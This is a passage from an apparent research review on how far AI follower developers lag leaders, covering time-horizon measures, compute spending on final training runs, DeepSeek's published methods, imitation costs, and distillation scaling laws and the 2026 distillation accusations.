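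The data points flatten slightly at the top, and a more flexible curve fitted them better. That curve levels off at a maximum task length, so if it held at every scale, the time horizon would be a bounded measure and followers would eventually catch up. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two model families decisive, and that evidence cannot show what happens in much larger training runs.

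Fogelson and colleagues' illustration with METR's data, in which the follower moves along the leader's trend at 55% of the speed, shows how far the paired measures can separate. Their published constants give these figures for the start of each year, with time horizons in hours of human work:

| Year | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Gap in success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
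| 2028 | 30 hours | 2.3 hours | 47 points |
| 2031 | 1,040 hours | 16 hours | 22 points |
| 2034 | 37,000 hours | 113 hours | 5 points |

By 2034 the follower can do almost any four-hour task, while the leader can do projects that would take one person about 18 years. The later rows extend the trend far beyond any task METR has timed. Compared with METR's data, the formula for independent errors also understates how much task length falls when a user needs high reliability. Task length at 50% success is about five times the length at 80% in the data, but only 3.1 times in the formula.

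### Contests where rank decides

Sometimes the size of a lead does not matter. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a leader scoring 99.02% wins the whole contract over a follower scoring 99.01%. The leader can keep winning even as both scores converge on the same ceiling, as long as it stays slightly ahead. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such rewards from their theorems because the rewards depend on both developers' capabilities at once.

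Pilz and colleagues give examples of competition in which a small advantage can bring a large reward. A trader with slightly faster software can exploit a tiny price difference before anyone else does. In a lawsuit, each side tries to defeat the other's argument, and entertainment companies compete for limited attention. Gundlach and colleagues compare such competition to running, where small differences in speed decide who wins. They add that a competitor can look for situations unfamiliar to its opponent, so two models with nearly the same average loss may be unevenly matched.

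Chance reduces the value of a tiny lead. Suppose a buyer gives two models the same number of tasks and picks the one that completes more. If their true success rates are 99% and 98% and each gets 100 tasks, the better model wins about 61% of the time, ties 21% and loses 18%. At 99.9% and 99.8%, they tie three-quarters of the time, even though the weaker model makes twice as many errors on average. With 10,000 tasks, a model with a 99% success rate would beat one with 98% almost every time. A leader with a success rate near 100% can therefore count on winning only if the models are compared on enough tasks. Trading may come close to meeting this condition, since firms compete many times a day.

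A leader can also keep benefiting from having been ahead after its performance advantage is gone. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or used its early profits to grow and cut costs.

### Chess engines and human champions

Chess is a useful test because computers passed the best humans long ago. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a specialised supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Twelve years later, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. The leading engine today, Stockfish, is free, and its developers say version 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware.

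The engines still differ. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more. Version 19 won more than three times as many game pairs against its predecessor as it lost. A 44-point lead means an expected score of only 56%, and even that lead is hard to see in ordinary games. As Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, the best engines would keep drawing from the normal starting position, so their tournaments begin from positions that favour one side.

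The differences between engines therefore matter for winning an engine championship but not for beating a grandmaster. Differences between AI systems likewise matter to a company whose rivals also use AI. Chess favours followers in two ways that other fields may not. Anyone can download Stockfish, so a phone owner doesn't have to train an engine. And human champions improve very slowly, so the level needed to beat them hardly rises.

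### Harms at a threshold and harms from relative strength

Most of the harm from some dangerous capabilities becomes possible once a model reaches a certain level. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reliably helping someone to exploit a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps towards making a biological or chemical weapon. A model that can do these things is dangerous even if better models exist.

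For such harms, the time lag matters more than the capability gap. If having a tenth of the leader's compute puts developers 10 months behind, they cross the threshold 10 months after the leader does, however far ahead the leader is by then.

Other harms depend on how strong the attacker is relative to the defender. Hackers who face an active security team, for example, have to find flaws before the team fixes them and adapt when it responds. A lasting gap between the leader's model and a follower's protects people if the defenders have the better model, but harms them if the attackers do.

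A single capability score may be a poor guide to who would win a conflict. Fogelson and colleagues note that one model might be slightly better at finding vulnerabilities and another at repairing them or detecting intruders. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military scenarios in which greater investment favoured attackers in some cases and defenders in others. If both sides' models reach a performance ceiling, defenders can no longer rely on having the better model, though they might run more copies of their own or run them faster.

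Safety tests have a similar problem when they measure how often a model misbehaves but not how much harm it does. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

H = ε·r^t,

where ε is the rate of misbehaviour and the harm per incident grows r-fold a year as models become more capable. If the rate halves every year while the harm per incident triples, expected harm grows by 50% a year. Over the same period, the model's score on the safety test approaches 100%.

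### Whether capability has natural units

Lewis objects that no scale of general AI capability has meaningful units. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, but Lewis thinks it has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

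Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the time horizon would be a better scale. If the time horizon rises as a power of compute, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute falls further behind in hours but stays the same distance behind on the logarithmic scale. A follower on a fixed budget falls further behind on both scales. Yet both followers gain on the leader in their success rate on one-hour tasks, even though that measure ranks the models in the same order.

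This objection undermines claims about the size of a gap, but not claims about who is ahead or by how many months.

Vaintrob's *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, because the scores stretch some parts of the capability range and squeeze others. The post makes exceptions for measures that estimate real quantities, such as the length of tasks a model can do, the time people save by using it, or the profit it earns. It also suggests looking at what people will pay for different models.

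Fogelson and colleagues similarly reply that the choice of measure should depend on what a capability is worth or what damage it does. They imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible between checks. This engineer gains less and less from better models because success rates cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to give the AI the longest possible project at a tolerable risk of failure, and keeps gaining as the leader's models improve.

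The gap in value between two models can also depend on the cost of errors. Suppose the leader's model succeeds at 99.9% of tasks and the follower's at 99%. If each failure costs $10 to fix, the leader's model is worth 9 cents more per task. If each failure costs $100,000, the same gap in accuracy makes it worth $900 more per task.

Value is harder to measure than accuracy, and it may not follow capability closely. Lewis notes that time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, but METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up. The price customers will pay also depends on what competitors offer.

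Even so, value to users affects the gap between leaders and followers, because leaders need revenue to pay for larger training runs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify the cost, the difference in compute may shrink. That could happen if most customers are like the first engineer and stop paying more once a model does their usual tasks reliably.

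## What followers save when methods are published and success is proven

The training compute compared so far excludes the experiments a developer runs before the final training run, such as testing methods on small models, comparing mixtures of training data, and sometimes training a model that it never releases. A follower can skip some of this work if a leader publishes its methods. Even without the methods, knowing that the leader succeeded can help, because the follower no longer risks spending money on something impossible.

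### How much goes on the final run

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that 9.6% of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models. They also estimated this share for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

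| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three shares are rough estimates. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from press reports of documents shown to investors and estimated the cost of each run. It assumed that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give $400 million or more, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of OpenAI's total. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

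The figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, so experiments account for a smaller share of total FLOP than of total spending.

Because of this split, the ratio between two developers' budgets can be very different from the ratio between their training runs. Suppose a leader has an R&D budget of 100 units and spends 10 on its final run. A follower with a budget of 10 could afford the same run if it needed no experiments, so the compute ratio would be 1 even though the leader's budget is ten times as large. If the follower also had to spend nine-tenths of its budget on exploration, the compute ratio would be 10.

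The real companies are closer to the second case. OpenAI's R&D budget was 35 times MiniMax's, and its spending on final runs was 15 times as large. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 and 18. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a ratio of 35 means a lag of 16 months and a ratio of 15 means a lag of 12. By this measure, spending proportionally less on exploration saved MiniMax four months and Z.ai about one.

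Denain and Wu had expected followers to need less exploration than a leader. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai hardly does, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Spending on compute is growing, though. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025 and puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for compute of all kinds at about $50 billion.

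### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for a final training run comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the later stages took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares this with estimates of $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4.

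The reported number of hours is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that much computation in the reported hours requires about a third of an H800's top 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run. A general formula in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently gives about 2.5 million hours.

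But the $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had already used V3's two main architectural features in a full model, DeepSeek-V2. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of training the R1-series reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the last stage of V3's training.

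If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of its R&D compute as those of the other three companies, $5.6 million would imply a total R&D compute cost of $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek may divide its budget differently and the same research can serve several models. Still, $5.6 million is closer to what a competent follower would have paid to copy V3 exactly than to what DeepSeek paid to develop it.

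### What a published recipe contains

DeepSeek's report gives followers many technical details they can use. It sets out the architecture in equations and explains how the company divided the work among 2,048 chips and did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. It has sections on the data, the training settings and the reinforcement-learning method. It also includes ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see its effect.

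Some of the instructions are exact enough to copy directly, such as DeepSeek-V3's method for balancing the load across experts. A mixture-of-experts model wastes computing power if its router sends most tokens to a few experts. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable number, which is added to the expert's score when the router chooses. After every training step, it lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The number affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get. A follower can write this in a few lines of code, without having to invent it or test whether it works in a model of V3's size.

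Other parts of the recipe are missing. DeepSeek released V3's parameters but not the text it was trained on, and better data accounted for most of the gains in the experiment with public methods and datasets described earlier. Such reports also concentrate on what worked, so a follower that wants to change something may have to repeat unreported failures. Meta disclosed more than most when it published *OPT*, its paper on a model built to match OpenAI's GPT-3, with a logbook of the project.

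Published improvements can also save less compute together than their separate results predict. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements to language models one at a time, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute. When they combined the improvements in one model, the saving was 7.9-fold. A follower therefore has to run some experiments of its own even if every method it uses is public.

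Adoption can be slow too, as it was for multi-query attention. When a language model writes, it compares each new token with stored information about all the earlier ones. It does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own store, and for long texts these stores fill the chip's memory. In 2019 Noam Shazeer of Google published multi-query attention, which lets all the heads share one store. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that this hardly changed translation quality and did not speed up training, but cut the time to write a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8.

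Few developers adopted the method at first. Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that most models in 2019 were too small for memory to be a problem. Google used the method in PaLM in 2022, and the developers of the open-weight models StarCoder and Falcon adopted it later. DeepSeek-V3 saves memory differently, by storing a compressed version of the information. DeepSeek published that method too, so leaders can now copy it from a follower.

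### Knowing that it can be done

A leader's success helps followers even if the leader explains nothing. Suppose there are five possible ways to build a new kind of model, each costing $20 million to try. A pioneer thinks there is a 30% chance that exactly one of them works, and has no idea which. It tries them in turn until one works or all have failed.

If one of the five works, the pioneer needs three attempts on average, which cost $60 million. If none works, it makes all five attempts and loses $100 million. Its expected cost is

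0.3 × $60 million + 0.7 × $100 million = $88 million,

and for that it gets only a 30% chance of success. The project breaks even if success is worth $88 million / 0.3, or about $293 million.

| Developer | Chance of success | Expected cost | Value of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 30% | $88 million | $293 million |
| Follower that knows one approach works | 100% | $60 million | $60 million |
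| Follower that knows which approach works | 100% | $20 million | $20 million |

If the model would be worth $200 million, the pioneer should not start, while a follower that knows one of the approaches works can expect a profit of $140 million. This follower still needs three attempts on average, the same as a pioneer that succeeds, so its search costs just as much. Proof of feasibility removes the risk of wasting all the money, but only information about the method reduces the number of attempts.

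The example also suggests that the pioneer will be a developer with more confidence in the method than its rivals. A developer that puts the chance of success at 50% breaks even at $160 million, so it would go ahead with the $200 million project while more doubtful rivals waited. If it succeeded, they would change their minds. In practice, followers usually also learn a little about the method from rumours, the behaviour of the leader's product or the people they hire.

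### GPT-3, o1 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study by Ben Cottier covering models up to 2022, traces how other developers caught up. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, in December 2020. The first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and came out in May 2022.

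Cottier thinks DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably models improved with scale. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most sped up the spread of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software for large training runs. This is what the expected-cost example predicts for developers that already have the means.

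The effect of publication may not have been very large. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's capabilities, or the scaling laws behind them, about six months later (90% interval 1 to 18 months).

Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Most of the difference came from Meta's newer chips, which were up to six times as efficient, rather than from published research. Including experiments, the estimates are $49 million and $6 million, but they assume that experiments cost some multiple of the final run, so we can't tell from them whether Meta needed fewer experiments. In March 2022, too late for Meta's run, DeepMind published a better way to divide compute between parameters and data, which cuts the cost of matching GPT-3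 to about a third.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a purer example of success proven without a published method. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, with the chart of scores against compute described earlier, but did not publish how it trained the model. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and *LLMs4All* rates its reasoning as equal to o1's. DeepSeek must have made much of this progress sooner, since it was already using a model from the R1 series to train V3 in December.

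Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. At 14-fold yearly growth, the lag formula predicts that a developer with a tenth of the compute will be about 10 months behind. DeepSeek caught up faster than that, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag was probably longer than it appeared. The first gains from a new method may also take unusually little compute to copy.

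DeepSeek published its method for R1, and later followers could start from it. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax's reasoning model M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $0.53 million. That excludes the cost of the underlying model, which MiniMax had trained on another 7.5 trillion tokens beforehand.

Epoch AI gives an example from outside language models, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute and scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

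Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, and a method that both use doesn't change the ratio of their effective compute.

### Imitation in other industries

Economists have measured what imitators save in older industries. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that, on average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing it and took 70% as long. Imitations already existed for 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated what one would cost for the other 14.

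Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40% of the innovator's or above 90%. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because outsiders could not easily get the know-how the innovator had built up over years of making similar products. Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, or by about 30% for prescription drugs.

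If the average of 65% also held for AI developers' compute budgets, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could do as much as a pioneer with about 15% of it. At 14-fold yearly growth, the follower's lag would fall from a little over 10 months to about eight and a half.

The comparison is loose because Mansfield counts the costs of building factories and launching the product, which an imitator also has to pay. An AI follower might save more, since so much of a leader's spending goes on exploration. But Z.ai's accounts suggest that some followers still spend heavily on exploration.

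### Methods that work best at large scale

A published method may be of little use to a developer that cannot afford large training runs. Sanderson and colleagues distinguish methods that help at every scale from those that help mainly when training uses a lot of compute. They measure a method's gain as the compute needed to reach a given performance without it, divided by the compute needed with it. The biggest gains came from methods that need a lot of compute. They credit the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with a gain of 20-fold to 50-fold, and mixture of experts with 7-fold to 11-fold. Two methods that help at every scale, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings, gave gains of about 1.7-fold each.

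They also trained small language models with and without several methods. A gain below 1 means that the method wasted compute.

| Method | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

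As expected, the first two methods harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. But the gains from the other methods were smaller in the larger model, so they may also depend on scale. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped the runs long before the models had finished learning.

Gundlach and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion, studied the period from 2012 to 2023. An earlier estimate had put the total gain from better methods over that period at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than 100-fold in small models. In their reconstruction, 88% of the progress (measured in orders of magnitude) came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger was the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to Transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high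 loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The other change was a better balance between model size and data. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

This objection is strongest for a university group or a developer with $1,000. It matters much less for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, whose runs are large by any earlier standard. DeepSeek-V3 used mixture of experts, which Sanderson and colleagues think helps most above 10^23 FLOP, and its training run used over 30 times that much compute. It performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and used better chips. But as noted earlier, most later models look efficient compared with Llama 3.1 405B.

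Josephson, who worked on the same study, argues that developers also need a lot of compute to discover such methods. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders have.

If Josephson is right, publication helps followers most with methods they could not have found themselves. A developer that tested multi-query attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have found that it wasted a third of the compute and dropped it. That developer can learn from a leader's paper that the method is worth using in a large model.

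### Skill and secrecy

Published papers don't convey all the knowledge needed to replicate a model. In Rethink Priorities' study, a shortage of skilled people was the second-biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, after access to compute. Cottier estimates that replicating GPT-3 with a total compute budget of $2 million would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI developers had. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience could have done it, because they could afford more failed runs and less efficient training. Extra compute can therefore substitute for skill, but followers are short of compute.

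Skilled people take their knowledge with them when they change employers. OpenAI researchers have gone to the French developer Mistral, for example. But skilled people also move to the leading developers, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Leaders have also become more secretive. In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than in the previous three years. OpenAI's silence about how it trained o1 fits that forecast. Cottier also thinks publication delays had already slowed followers. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for about nine, partly to postpone wide access to such models.

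A company that sells a model cannot hide what the model can do. Keeping only the methods secret slows followers but does not stop them. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, and DeepSeek still had a comparable model within months. To also hide that a capability is feasible, a leader would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue from selling it.

Mertens and colleagues' study of 809 models provides the best recent evidence on how much know-how stays inside companies. They find that differences between companies' methods explain 14% to 18% of the variation in scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. They also break down the improvement between pairs of models into its sources. The first pair below is the best models at the start and end of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is two models that just pass a score of 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's much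 smaller Minitron 4B. The figures are changes in log-odds, and rounding affects the totals.

| Source of change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The company's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than private methods. OpenAI's methods gave it an estimated advantage over Meta equivalent to a little over twice the compute, or three to four months at 14-fold yearly growth. Private methods mattered more below the frontier. Minitron 4B needed a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute, and about half of that saving (in orders of magnitude) came from methods specific to Nvidia, which a follower would not learn from published papers.

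The frontier estimate is shaky, however. Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's summary. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute would contribute about 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement. The standard error of OpenAI's company effect is also nearly as large as the effect, so OpenAI's private advantage could be very large or zero. The study also leaves out reasoning models, where leaders may keep more of their methods secret.

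Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But their measure of a company's own methods includes its use of stronger "teacher" models to train smaller ones, so some of what looks like private know-how may come from another model's outputs.

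## Distillation from a leader's model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distil their own best models into smaller, cheaper versions. A follower that distils a leader's model benefits from training compute that the leader paid for. American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission during much of 2026, but nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress.

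### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer usually distils a model in four steps:

1. It collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers each prompt.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. The student trains on the remaining answers by predicting the next token, so it becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

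RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture on training language models, separates this everyday meaning of distillation from an older technical one, in which the student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. The ordinary pretraining loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In technical distillation, the loss is

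L = −Σ p(a)·ln q(a),

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. (Some versions first flatten both sets of probabilities with a setting called temperature.)

Suppose that after "my sister's name is", the teacher gives 50% to Anna, 30% to Maria and 20% to Ruth. A student that assigns each name a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. The lowest possible loss is 1.03, which the student reaches by matching the teacher exactly. The teacher's probabilities show the student how likely each name is, whereas an ordinary text would show it only one name.

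Calculating this loss requires the teacher's full probabilities. A developer has these for its own models and for open-weight models, but *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, points out that companies don't reveal them to customers who use a model over the internet. A rival can still train on the text of the answers, and on the reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) if the leader shows them. It can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

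### Why a worked solution saves compute

If the teacher gives only the final answer to a problem, the student has one or two tokens to learn from and no indication of how to reach that answer. A worked solution contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues note that reasoning traces give a student a reusable training signal because they set out the intermediate steps. In their experiments, students gained some ability even from the summaries that companies show in place of full traces.

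A model can also learn to solve problems by trial and error, but it has to generate many failed attempts. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. Suppose a model with N parameters solves a problem 1% of the time and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. It needs 100 attempts on average to get one correct solution, which takes 1,000,000N operations, and training on that solution takes another 30,000N. If a teacher supplies the solution, the student's developer only needs the 30,000N operations for training, so trial and error uses about 34 times as much compute.

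If the model already solves the problem half the time, trial and error costs only 1.7 times as much. A teacher is therefore most useful when the student is new to a type of problem. (The example leaves out the teacher's own compute, which a follower pays for as a customer, and anything the student might learn from its failures.)

### A scaling law for distillation

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied when distillation beats ordinary pretraining. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some experiments varied the student's size and data with a fixed teacher, and others varied the teacher with a fixed student. The students learned from the probabilities their teachers assigned to every possible next token.

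The fitted law is

L_S = L_T + M·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(-c0) · (1 + (L_T / (d1·L_own))^(1/f1))^(-c1·f1)

L_S is the student's loss on real text and L_T is the teacher's. N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L_own is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the scaling law for compute. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

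The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus an error from imperfect imitation. The error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, but it grows with M, which rises as the teacher gets better because a weak student has more trouble matching a stronger teacher's probabilities. Beyond a certain point, the imitation error grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on the teacher's loss, not directly on the teacher's size. A follower with a small model may therefore do better with a mid-range teacher than with the leader's best one.

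A follower can save compute by distilling a leader's model because the leader has already trained the teacher. When a teacher already exists, distillation works better than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. Above that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. Ordinary training is also the better use of compute if a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student.

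In one comparison, distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 took about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training. Distilling a student with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 took about half. The paper labels these figures as including the compute used to train the teacher, but that contradicts its main results, so the figures probably exclude it.

These savings are modest, and they may not apply to followers that can see only the text a teacher model produces. Busbridge and colleagues expected their broader findings to hold for that kind of distillation but did not test this. Their training text was also poorly suited to teaching reasoning, the area with the largest reported gains from distillation.

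### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known evidence that distillation works for reasoning comes from DeepSeek. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce a set of 800,000 examples, and trained several smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on the text. These students had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek gave one of the Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no help from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports these scores, in percent:

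| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
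| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning on all four tests, and by 26 points on AIME. It also took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. This excludes the pretraining of the Qwen model, without which the examples would have been of little use.

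The comparison is weaker evidence about larger student models. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning brought little improvement in smaller models and substantial gains only in larger ones. The clearest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from the full-sized V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's, after about 5.3 million attempts at problems. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can still train a large model, so distillation may give it less of an advantage than it gave the small Qwen models.

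### The 2023 study of imitation

Two years earlier, distillation had looked much less promising. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of knowledge and programming, the imitators did no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes did worse. The imitators had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers often missed the factual errors in their answers.

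Imitating ChatGPT at one task worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of a trivia test, the student's accuracy on that test came close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data or better base models, and recommended that developers of open models concentrate on improving base models.

Developers have since had both larger training sets and better base models. RLHF Book's examples of public training sets for this stage grew from about 10 million tokens in 2023 to about 10 billion in 2025. DeepSeek's set was about 27 times as large as the biggest in the 2023 study, and the base models it used were much better. The teachers were also now reasoning models, which write out their working. In mathematics and programming, developers can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

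*CoTJudger* (2026), which measured wasted steps in models' reasoning, found that distilled models still often pick up a teacher's wordiness without its ability to check its own work. Their longer answers could be less reliable.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic accepted that distillation is legitimate in general, but objected that the companies had broken its terms and its ban on use from China. It also argued that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against misuse.

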